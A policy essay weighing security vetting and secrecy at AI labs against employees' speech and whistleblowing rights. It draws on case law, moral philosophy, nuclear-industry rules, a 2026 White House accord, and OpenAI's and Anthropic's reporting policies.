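Consent is a weaker justification when the government demands it. Under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, officials generally may not make someone give up a constitutional right to get a job, contract or grant, even if they could have refused the benefit for almost any other reason. In *Perry v. Sindermann* (1972), a Texas state college declined to renew the contract of a teacher who had criticized its board of regents. The Supreme Court held that he could sue even if he had no right to the job. The next year, in *Lefkowitz v. Turley*, it ruled for two architects who faced a five-year ban from public contracts under New York law because they had refused to waive their right against self-incrimination.

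The doctrine has limits. Snepp lost his case, and the government can clearly require people to keep the secrets it gives them. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Court distinguished between conditions that define what a program pays for and conditions that control what recipients say outside it. It struck down a requirement that American groups adopt a policy against prostitution to receive federal money for fighting AIDS abroad. On this reasoning, the Pentagon may require a lab's staff to keep classified test results secret, but it would have trouble requiring them to stop campaigning for a pause in AI development.

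### What a worker cannot sign away

Suppose a researcher with other job offers, full information and a large salary promises never to disclose anything about her lab's models. She has given up her own interest in speaking, but the people a dangerous model might hurt also have an interest in hearing her, and they haven't agreed to her silence. Nor have her spouse and friends consented to the investigators' collection of their details, which she must provide.

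California's Civil Code recognizes this distinction. It lets a person waive a law meant solely for her own benefit, but not one that exists for a public reason. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied a similar idea to speech in *Overbey v. Mayor of Baltimore* (2019). Ashley Overbey had settled a police misconduct claim against the city for $63,000 and promised not to disparage the police. When she answered hostile comments on a newspaper's website, the city kept half the money. The court refused to enforce the promise because the public's interest in hearing about police misconduct outweighed the city's interest in her silence.

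*Overbey* involved a city government and a woman's account of her own experience, so it doesn't free a lab worker to publish technical secrets. A defender of secrecy can also argue that the public has an interest in keeping dangerous information from thieves, and that one employee shouldn't decide for everyone whether to release it. That argument is serious, but it depends on how much harm secrecy prevents, not on whether the worker consented.

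### The argument from catastrophe

People who argue from the size of the danger also rely on four claims:

- A stolen or sabotaged model could harm millions of people.
- Strict rules for staff make that less likely.
- The rules cost a few thousand workers some privacy and freedom.
- It is right to impose a small cost on a few people to spare many people a much larger one.

A skeptic can respond to the claim about millions of victims by pointing out that a theft may not lead to disaster. Nobody has shown that Linwei Ding's theft from Google injured anyone. Supporters reply that even a small chance of an enormous loss deserves attention. They usually argue from expected value, which is the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. If a theft had one chance in a thousand of leading to a million deaths, the expected loss would be a thousand deaths.

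Even so, a rule should be judged by how much it reduces the danger, not by the total danger. If technical limits on copying already prevent most thefts, a rule about foreign roommates deserves credit only for any further thefts it prevents. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Human Reliability Program* contains a version of this principle. Before nominating a position outside the program's standard categories, a manager must look for physical or administrative controls that would make the designation unnecessary, and use them if practicable. There is little evidence that vetting prevents theft at AI labs, so supporters can't assume that a large danger justifies every measure against it.

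### Do rights yield to numbers?

Nozick denied that a benefit to many people justifies imposing a burden on a few. A patient may accept a painful operation because it will make her healthier. But when a society makes one person suffer to benefit others, that person gets nothing in return. Nozick concluded that rights are side constraints, or limits on what anyone may do to achieve any goal. They hold even when breaking one would prevent worse violations, so a person may not kill one innocent to stop a murderer from killing three.

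Applied to AI labs, this view restrains the government more than it restrains employers. Nozick's rights protect people mainly against force, theft and fraud, and a lab that turns away someone who won't answer its questions commits none of these. A federal law that forced unwilling labs to investigate unwilling staff would be harder for him to accept, however many people it protected. In a footnote, though, he left open whether side constraints may be violated to avoid "catastrophic moral horror." Supporters of strict controls would say they are trying to prevent such a horror.

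In "Taking Rights Seriously," a 1970 essay in The New York Review of Books, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that if people have a right to free speech, the government can't silence them merely because it expects society to be better off. It may do so to protect a more important right or prevent a catastrophe, but "the emergency must be genuine." He also wanted officials to weight the gravity of a harm by its likelihood.

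That formula protects rights less than Dworkin hoped. He took it from Judge Learned Hand, who had used it in 1950 to uphold the convictions of eleven Communist Party leaders for conspiring to advocate the overthrow of the government. If the imagined disaster is large enough, it still looks enormous after being heavily discounted for improbability. Officials who used the formula for AI would need some evidence for the probability as well as a frightening account of the harm.

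Supporters of controls have a stronger reply in Dworkin's exception for competing rights. For Dworkin, a competing right is one that a person could demand on her own behalf, whatever the majority wanted. Protection from violence is a plausible example, so someone who might be killed with the help of a stolen model could claim it. A lab could not claim such a right to protect its profits, nor could the public claim one to a national lead in AI. In *Security as a Basic Right (After 9/11)*, Waldron (2009) draws on Henry Shue's book *Basic Rights* to consider the related idea that security may be a precondition for enjoying any rights at all. Even if this is true, supporters have to show that a particular rule makes people safer.

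Dworkin also held that officials should treat wrongly restricting a right as a worse mistake than extending it too far. The American rules on clearances and the Human Reliability Program instead resolve doubts against the individual. Both approaches can make sense if they apply to different things. An agency may reasonably keep someone it isn't sure about away from plutonium or model weights, because nobody has a right to handle them. But people have a right to criticize their government and the companies that affect their lives, so when officials doubt whether an opinion is harmful, they should favor the speaker.

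### Where would the threshold be?

Many philosophers take a middle position called threshold deontology, under which rights hold until respecting them would lead to a sufficiently terrible result. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics*, Larry Alexander and Michael Moore give the example of a threshold theorist who might forbid torturing an innocent person to save two lives but allow it to save a thousand. On a sliding-scale version, the threshold rises with the seriousness of the wrong. Much less would then have to be at stake to justify logging who opens the model weights than searching a worker's psychiatric records or jailing her for giving a warning.

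Critics ask why torture should be permissible to save a thousand lives but not nine hundred. They also object that a sliding scale amounts to weighing consequences with extra weight on certain wrongs. An arbitrary line may still be better than none, and lawmakers routinely draw them. California, for example, set its definition of catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

Uncertainty is a greater problem for AI. In the torture example, everyone knows that a thousand people will die, while a rule at an AI lab might slightly lower the chance of a theft that might lead to a disaster. Alexander and Moore say that philosophers of this school have only recently begun to ask how to treat uncertain outcomes. These philosophers haven't agreed on whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths crosses a threshold of a thousand deaths. A threshold view can therefore permit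 strict controls in principle, but a lab can't use it to decide which ones to adopt.

### Special duties for dangerous jobs

The best moral case for strict rules is that someone who takes control of something that could kill many people also takes on a duty to show that others can trust her with it. This case rests on the power that some workers hold, not on weighing their losses against other people's safety.

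The Human Reliability Program puts this idea into practice for people who can reach large amounts of bomb-grade material, handle nuclear explosives or know the weak points in their protection during transport. Each person needs a clearance and must pass a supervisor's review, a medical assessment, a management evaluation and a security review every year. They take random drug and alcohol tests at least once every 12 months, and failing to appear within two hours counts as a refusal. They must immediately tell the program's medical staff about any condition that needs medication. They must also report colleagues who show signs of unreliability, such as moodiness, unusual stress or hostility toward authority.

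These rules are far more intrusive than most proposals for AI labs, but they also give workers some protection. Temporary removal from nuclear duties is not in itself a reason to cut a worker's pay. If the Energy Department revokes her certification, she can have a lawyer and question witnesses at a hearing, though she has to show that the decision was clearly wrong or that extraordinary circumstances justify an exception. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protected conduct* allows an employee of a department contractor to file a complaint if her employer retaliates against her for telling officials or Congress about a substantial and specific danger.

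The protections may not last as long as the duties. The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), a rule published in May, would have made many regulations expire unless the department extended them. The Human Reliability Program regulations would have expired after five years and the whistleblower protections after one. The department withdrew the rule in July after objections, but an identical proposal remained pending, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's summary, *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026).

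At an AI lab, the argument from special duties applies to an engineer who can copy the weights or secretly alter a model, and at least as well to the executives who decide whether to release the model. It doesn't apply to an engineer who maintains the billing software. It is unclear whether it applies to a researcher who is a risk only because she knows a dangerous idea, since she would still have the duty among friends and in her next job.

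Special duties can also require people to speak. The National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics requires members to notify their employer and any other appropriate authority when their judgment is overruled in circumstances that endanger life or property. Most AI researchers aren't bound by that code, but the reasoning applies to them. If access to a dangerous model gives a researcher a special duty to protect it from thieves, it also gives her a duty to warn people when the model itself is unsafe.

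### Weighing theft against silence

Even people who care only about preventing disasters have a reason to value warnings. Secrecy can protect a model from thieves, but it can also hide a hazard inside the lab from anyone who would fix it. A simple calculation shows how the two effects compare.

Suppose that over some period a lab has a 10 percent chance of losing a model to theft, and that strict controls cut this to 6 percent. Suppose also that there is a 5 percent chance that the lab has a serious hazard its managers are hiding. Without the controls, staff would expose such a hazard half the time. With them, frightened staff would expose it only 20 percent of the time. The controls then have two effects:

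- fall in the chance of theft: 0.10 − 0.06 = 0.04
- rise in the chance of a hazard that stays hidden: 0.05 × (0.50 − 0.20) = 0.015

In the table, the damage from a theft is 1. If a hidden hazard would do equal damage, the controls are worthwhile, because 0.04 is greater than 0.015. They do more harm than good if the hazard would do more than about 2.7 times as much damage as the theft (0.04 ÷ 0.015 ≈ 2.7).

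| Damage from a hidden hazard | Expected loss without controls | Expected loss with controls | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.100 | Controls |
| 2.7 | About 0.17 | About 0.17 | Nearly equal |
| 5 | 0.225 | 0.260 | No controls |

These numbers are only illustrations, and their true values are unknown. Nobody knows how many thefts went undetected beyond the few that are known, how often managers hide serious hazards, or how often staff expose them. Nobody has measured how much vetting reduces theft at AI labs. Research on monitoring and on the China Initiative suggests that strict rules can frighten people, but it doesn't show whether they would cut warnings by 30 percentage points or by three. The relative damage depends on what future models can do and who steals them.

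The calculation still helps to identify the source of the disagreement. If theft and a hidden hazard would do equal damage, and the chance of a hidden hazard is 5 percent, the controls would be worthwhile even if they silenced everyone, because their expected harm would rise only to 0.025. Someone who thinks that labs rarely hide hazards, and that theft is at least as dangerous, can therefore reasonably accept considerable silence. But if the chance of a hidden hazard were above about 13 percent, the original controls would do more harm than good even at equal damage, and people who expect the worst disasters to come from a lab's own mistakes have good reason to oppose them.

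The example also assumes that silencing staff doesn't affect the chance of theft, although staff often warn about weak security, as they did at OpenAI. If fear stopped such warnings and the chance of theft fell only to 9 percent, the controls would have a benefit of 0.01 and a harm of 0.015. The example also leaves out mistaken warnings and the harm that careless disclosures can do, both of which count in favor of controls, and it leaves out workers' rights.

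Officials and managers who estimate these numbers are likely to err in favor of secrecy, because they have records of discovered thefts but not of warnings that nobody sent.

The balance also depends heavily on which controls a lab chooses. Suppose a lab reduced theft by the same amount but gave staff a reporting route they trusted, so that the chance of exposing a hazard fell only from 50 to 45 percent. The added risk from silence would then be 0.0025 instead of 0.015, and the controls would do more harm than good only if a hidden hazard were more than 16 times as bad as a theft.

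## How could a lab be protected without silencing its staff?

A lab can get much of its security from how it stores its models and writes its contracts, which lets it ask less about its employees' private lives and opinions. Most of the designs for doing this already exist, often in aviation, banking or the nuclear industry.

### Lock up the file

Researchers need to run a model, change it and measure the results, which rarely requires direct access to the weights. A lab can keep the weights on locked servers and let researchers send jobs to those servers and get back only the results. Nevo recommends vetted interfaces of this kind, with caps on how fast data can leave. The few people who need freer access would work on a network with no outside connection.

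In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) described similar plans, which it called non-binding. An engineer who needed the weights would confirm her identity with a hardware device, give a reason and get a colleague's approval for temporary access. The company also planned to use fake weights as bait. Bait avoids many of the false alarms that behavior-scoring software produces, because almost nobody has an innocent reason to open it.

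These measures reduce the need to watch people, but they slow work down, since engineers have to wait for approvals and can't inspect everything directly. Nevo also wants government teams to attack important AI systems every quarter, sometimes with an insider's credentials. Such a test shows whether a disloyal employee could succeed, without anyone having to guess who is disloyal.

Technical limits don't stop a researcher from remembering an idea, and two colleagues who conspire can approve each other's requests. In May 2025 Anthropic said the security standard it was applying was not meant to protect against sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. It reasoned that the weapons risks that prompted the standard were more likely to come from outsiders defeating a model's safeguards than from the few employees able to steal the model.

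### Fewer people to vet

Restricting who can copy the weights also shrinks the group that needs deep vetting. If only 25 people can copy them instead of 1,000, the other 975 can keep their finances private. The main security drawback is that a spy could take a junior job and wait for promotion, so the lab has to check people again when they move to more sensitive work.

Restricting access also means that fewer employees can notice a mistake. Anthropic used to share the unredacted versions of its risk reports, which assess the dangers of its models, with all staff who had its regular internal clearance. Since July 2026 it has promised to share them with at least 200 employees instead, because it wanted to limit some of the most sensitive information to fewer people. The company expects employees who have read the full report to object if the public version leaves out too much. Guaranteeing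 a minimum number of informed readers takes little effort, and other labs could do the same.

For the people who still need deep vetting, the government could hold the files and send the lab only a recommendation, as Just Security suggests. Managers then wouldn't read about a researcher's foreign relatives or her divorce. But the lab couldn't tailor its precautions to a person's particular weakness, and the theft of OPM's files in 2015 shows that files held by the government can also be stolen. The lab also couldn't explain a rejection, so the researcher would need a right to challenge the agency directly.

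### Reasons and an appeal

If a lab suspects an employee, it may have to cut off her access within minutes. It can still treat her fairly by keeping her on full pay, giving her written reasons within a week or so, and letting her appeal to someone outside her management chain. These steps would protect speech as well as livelihoods, because a lab can quietly punish a critic by moving her off a project.

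In Britain, civil servants and contractors' employees who lose a clearance and fail in an internal appeal can appeal to the independent Security Vetting Appeals Panel. The panel advises the head of the department, who makes the final decision. It doesn't hear appeals from rejected job applicants. An AI lab could use a similar panel, perhaps shared with other labs so that no single employer chose its members.

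Telling a worker the reasons for a decision against her could alert her if she is a spy, or expose an informant. The lab can reduce the first risk by copying her work devices before it tells her anything, and the second by giving her only a summary of the reasons. When the decisive evidence must stay secret, British courts sometimes appoint a special advocate, a vetted lawyer who sees the evidence and argues for the person affected. But after seeing it, the advocate generally can't discuss the case with her, and so may never learn of an innocent explanation, such as that a suspicious payment came from her grandmother.

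### A rule against hunting for whistleblowers

In 2016 Jes Staley, then chief executive of the British bank Barclays, asked its security team to find out who had written an anonymous letter about a senior employee. The team failed, and in 2018 British regulators fined Staley £642,430 over the attempt. A lab that logs its staff's browsing, prompts and messages would probably have found the author.

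A lab could forbid its security staff to use monitoring data to identify people who make protected disclosures or organize their colleagues. To enforce this, the system would record every search of staff data and the reason for it, and someone outside the security team would check a sample. American aviation has a comparable rule. NASA collects voluntary safety reports from pilots and other aviation workers and removes their names. Federal regulations forbid the Federal Aviation Administration to use the reports to punish these workers, except in cases of accidents or crimes.

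OpenAI has adopted part of this idea. It says it cannot access the metadata that would identify someone who reports anonymously through its Integrity Line. That protection doesn't cover the work laptop on which the employee may have drafted her complaint. OpenAI's policy also lists unauthorized use of alternative communication channels as misconduct, so an employee who moves to a private app to avoid monitoring may break a rule.

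A thief could file a safety complaint and then claim that nobody may investigate him. The rule should therefore bar searches for whoever wrote a report but allow searches for whoever copied a file. If a search for the copier reveals a whistleblower, the investigators should keep her name from her managers.

### A list of secrets

Defense contractors often receive a classification guide that lists, item by item, which facts about a program are secret. A lab could write its nondisclosure agreements the same way, instead of using the usual promise to protect everything that isn't public.

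| On the list | Left off the list |
|---|---|
| Training techniques that a competitor could copy | Opinions about the lab, its managers and its products |
| How the lab stores and guards its weights | A researcher's estimate of the chance of disaster |
| The details of an unrepaired security flaw | The fact that managers ignored warnings about security |
| Dangerous answers that a model gave during a test | The fact that the model failed the test |

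A list like this would make speaking safer for staff because they could check it first. It would also apply William Saunders's distinction between trade secrets and merely confidential information. Anthropic already does something similar for the outside experts who review its risk reports. They must keep quiet about confidential intellectual property, national security matters and details such as a model's architecture, cost or size, but they may publish anything else, including complaints about how the company behaved during the review. The policy contains no such promise for employees.

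The last row of the table carries the most risk, because attackers who learn of a failed test know which model to try. A lab could reasonably ask staff to wait for a short, fixed period while it fixes the fault. It would also have to update the list as researchers discover new techniques, and it shouldn't punish anyone for revealing something that wasn't yet on the list.

### Faster review, and no gag on criticism

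Some writing mixes listed secrets with other material, so a lab may want to read it before publication. University research contracts offer a milder model for this review than the CIA's. They commonly give a company that funds research one to three months to read a paper and ask the researchers to remove the company's confidential information. A lab could give itself 15 days, require the reviewer to name the item on the list that each deletion protects, and treat silence as approval. The author could appeal to someone who doesn't work on the product she criticizes.

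A hurried reviewer may miss a leak, especially one that emerges only when a reader combines several harmless facts. Even 15 days is too long for a warning about a model due out that week, so statements with no technical content should not need review.

Banning non-disparagement agreements is the simplest of these reforms because it doesn't weaken security. A complete ban would also be clearer than Anthropic's promise to exempt safety concerns, since nobody would have to decide which criticisms count as safety concerns.

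### An inspector who understands the evidence

Confidential reporting works only if the recipient can evaluate the report. Wilson and colleagues point to a shortage of qualified technical staff in government agencies, and few engineers who could earn a lab's salary would accept an inspector's lower pay.

One model is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Congress created in 1988 to oversee safety at the plants that make American nuclear weapons. The board is independent of the Energy Department, which owns the plants, and its engineers have clearances and can inspect the sites. It can't order changes, but the energy secretary has to accept or reject its recommendations in writing, and the law makes the exchange public apart from any classified parts. A similar board for AI could rerun a disputed test and announce that it had made a recommendation, which would make inaction visible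 without revealing the AI model's answers.

A single office that received every warning could also see which ones were related. After the death of Joshua Dean, a Boeing whistleblower, ten more of the company's employees went public with safety concerns. Wilson and colleagues point out that each had seen hazards without knowing about the others, which made it easier for Boeing to dismiss their complaints one by one. Security compartments at an AI lab would isolate employees even more.

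An inspectorate would give more people access to the labs' secrets and create another set of files worth stealing. It would also need a new law. The Grassley bill would protect workers who report to the government, but it would not create an expert office to receive their reports.

### Lawyers who may see the secret

A worker with classified evidence needs legal advice before she reports it, because choosing the wrong recipient could be a crime. The court that approves foreign-intelligence surveillance offers a partial model. Since 2015, the law has required it to designate at least five people, all eligible for access to classified information, who can argue against the government's position. Congress could set up a similar panel of lawyers for whistleblowers, chosen by a court and vetted in advance. The added security risk would be small, because a few dozen lawyers could probably serve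 the whole industry.

The executive branch could undermine this protection by revoking the lawyers' clearances. In March 2025 President Trump revoked the clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer known for representing whistleblowers. A federal judge blocked the revocation that December, but a nine-month delay would be too long for a worker with an urgent warning.

### What may staff tell an evaluator?

OpenAI and the researchers it dismissed in 2026 disagree about what staff could properly tell outside organizations. A contract between a lab and its evaluator could settle most of that in advance. It would need to cover at least four things:

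- the subjects that staff may discuss freely
- who approves anything else, and how soon they must answer
- an official channel that keeps a record both sides can consult
- a promise not to punish good-faith answers on permitted subjects

The record would protect both the company and the employee, since it could prove or disprove a leak. But spies would target the evaluator's office, which may have weaker defenses than the lab.

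Anthropic's policy is an example of detailed terms for outside review. Reviewers receive the risk report with only the redactions needed to comply with legal prohibitions or protect the company's legal rights, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They may not have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with its staff. They also judge whether the company's redactions in the public version were justified. Anthropic has to hold such a review only if a model can dramatically speed up AI research and the public report omits something important, or if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one. The terms govern what reviewers may publish but not what an engineer may tell them informally.

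### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The accord describes four layers of control, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). A company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all three layers and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

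The accord creates no legal duties, but it leaves open the possibility of later laws. Trump called it "morally binding," while Anthropic's chief executive called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the same day, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet every deadline before its auditor has examined anything.

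None of the four layers gives an individual employee a way to reach the auditor or the committee. The committee hears from the teams that run the controls, whose work she may want to question. The accord's board committees could accept confidential, anonymous complaints from employees about safety, as American law has required the audit committees of listed companies to do for accounting since 2002. This would add almost no security risk, because directors already have a right to learn the company's secrets. They might still side with management. Companies would also have to promise protection from retaliation, since Leopold Aschenbrenner says OpenAI gave him a formal warning for sending his security memo to board members.

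The new auditing contracts are the best immediate chance to state what staff may tell auditors. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force that negotiated the deadlines, and his office sets federal vetting policy. He could therefore ask the labs for both stricter vetting and a protected way for staff to talk to auditors.

### Two companies' reporting policies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, surveyed AI companies for *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). OpenAI pointed to a public policy, while xAI and Anthropic said theirs were not public. Anthropic has since published its policy on reporting breaches of its safety rules and posted an expanded version in March 2026. OpenAI's and Anthropic's commitments differ considerably.

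| | OpenAI, January 2026 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What staff may report | Misconduct, and any good-faith concern about AI safety | Possible breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Anonymous reports | Yes | Yes |
| Who receives a safety report | The Compliance team | The officer who runs the policy, or an executive who doesn't report to that officer |
| What happens next | A review with experts, but no formal investigation | A prompt investigation |
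| Deadlines | For misconduct, two business days to acknowledge and normally 30 days for an update; none for safety concerns | None beyond "promptly" |
| When the board hears | If Compliance escalates the concern | Every quarter, and promptly if a confirmed breach poses a material safety risk |

OpenAI's policy covers more kinds of danger, but Anthropic's makes it harder for managers to suppress a report. AIWI noted that Anthropic's policy, as first published, was not a complete whistleblowing policy because it left other misconduct to unpublished company policies. AIWI also found that outside evaluators seemed able to use the channel.

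Suppose a lab releases a model that has failed a safety test, and a worker reports it. At OpenAI, an intentional breach of safety policy counts as misconduct, which can lead to a formal investigation with deadlines. But the policy lists noncompliance with the company's Preparedness Framework, its main set of safety rules, as an AI safety concern, which doesn't lead to such an investigation. How the report is handled may therefore depend on whether Compliance thinks someone broke the rules on purpose. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer who runs the safety policy decide whether the risks are acceptable, so a release they approved may not breach the policy at all. If the worker accuses that officer, at least one recipient of the report must be a board member.

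A worker may not be able to enforce either policy in court. AIWI warns that internal policies rarely create legal rights. It also cites research by Kohn and colleagues, who found that internal whistleblowers account for more than 90 percent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This figure shows that a lab can't protect its staff just by opening a hotline. It doesn't prove that reporting internally is riskier than reporting outside the company, because most people probably complain to their employer first.

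### One failed test under two designs

Suppose a researcher tests whether a new model can break into computer networks. The model exceeds the limit the lab set for itself, but its release is still scheduled for ten days later.

Under a strict design, the government vets everyone, test results stay inside their compartment, and staff may report concerns only to an inspector general. The inspector follows the timetable for urgent concerns in intelligence work, so a report can take 21 days to reach Congress. Under a mixed design, the lab secures the model weights and deeply vets only the people who can move them. Staff may report concerns to the board committee, an outside evaluator or a technical inspector, and may speak publicly about anything not on the list of secrets. The mixed design's timings are guesses, but a well-run lab could meet them.

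| | Strict design | Mixed design |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | She reports to the inspector general; she can't ask the safeguards team whether it has fixed the problem | She asks the safeguards team, then writes to the board committee and the evaluator |
| Day 3 | The inspector looks for an engineer with the right clearance | The evaluator reruns the test |
| Day 7 | The inspector is still reviewing the report | The evaluator confirms or corrects her result, and the committee meets |
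| Day 10 | The lab releases the model | The committee has delayed the release or approved it in writing; if it approved, she may tell the public that the model failed |
| Day 21 | Congress may receive the report | The public has known for 11 days, if the release went ahead |

If she is wrong, she may find out on the first day under the mixed design, when the safeguards team tells her about a filter it added last week. Under the strict design, she could spend three weeks pursuing a danger that no longer exists, because the people who could correct her are in another compartment.

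The strict design gives an adversary less information, though neither design exposes the model's weights. Under the strict design, a spy on the safeguards team wouldn't hear about the failed test, and no evaluator's office would have a copy of the results. Under the mixed design, a spy in either place could learn how the model broke into the test networks. Attackers would also learn from the worker's public statement that the model is worth trying, but not which prompts to use. That advantage would probably be brief, since anyone can experiment with a released model.

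The case for secrecy is stronger if the lab keeps the model for its own use. Outsiders then can't test it, so a public statement about the failure would reveal which model to steal, which a foreign intelligence service couldn't easily discover otherwise. This is a good argument for keeping even the fact of the failure among the board, the evaluator and the inspector.

Much of the strict design's delay has nothing to do with secrecy. The inspector could employ cleared engineers from the start, and a credible report could pause the release until they had checked the result. Wilson and colleagues note that aviation workers may already refuse work they reasonably believe breaks safety rules. A mistaken researcher could hold up a product for a few days, but an adversary would learn almost nothing from the pause.
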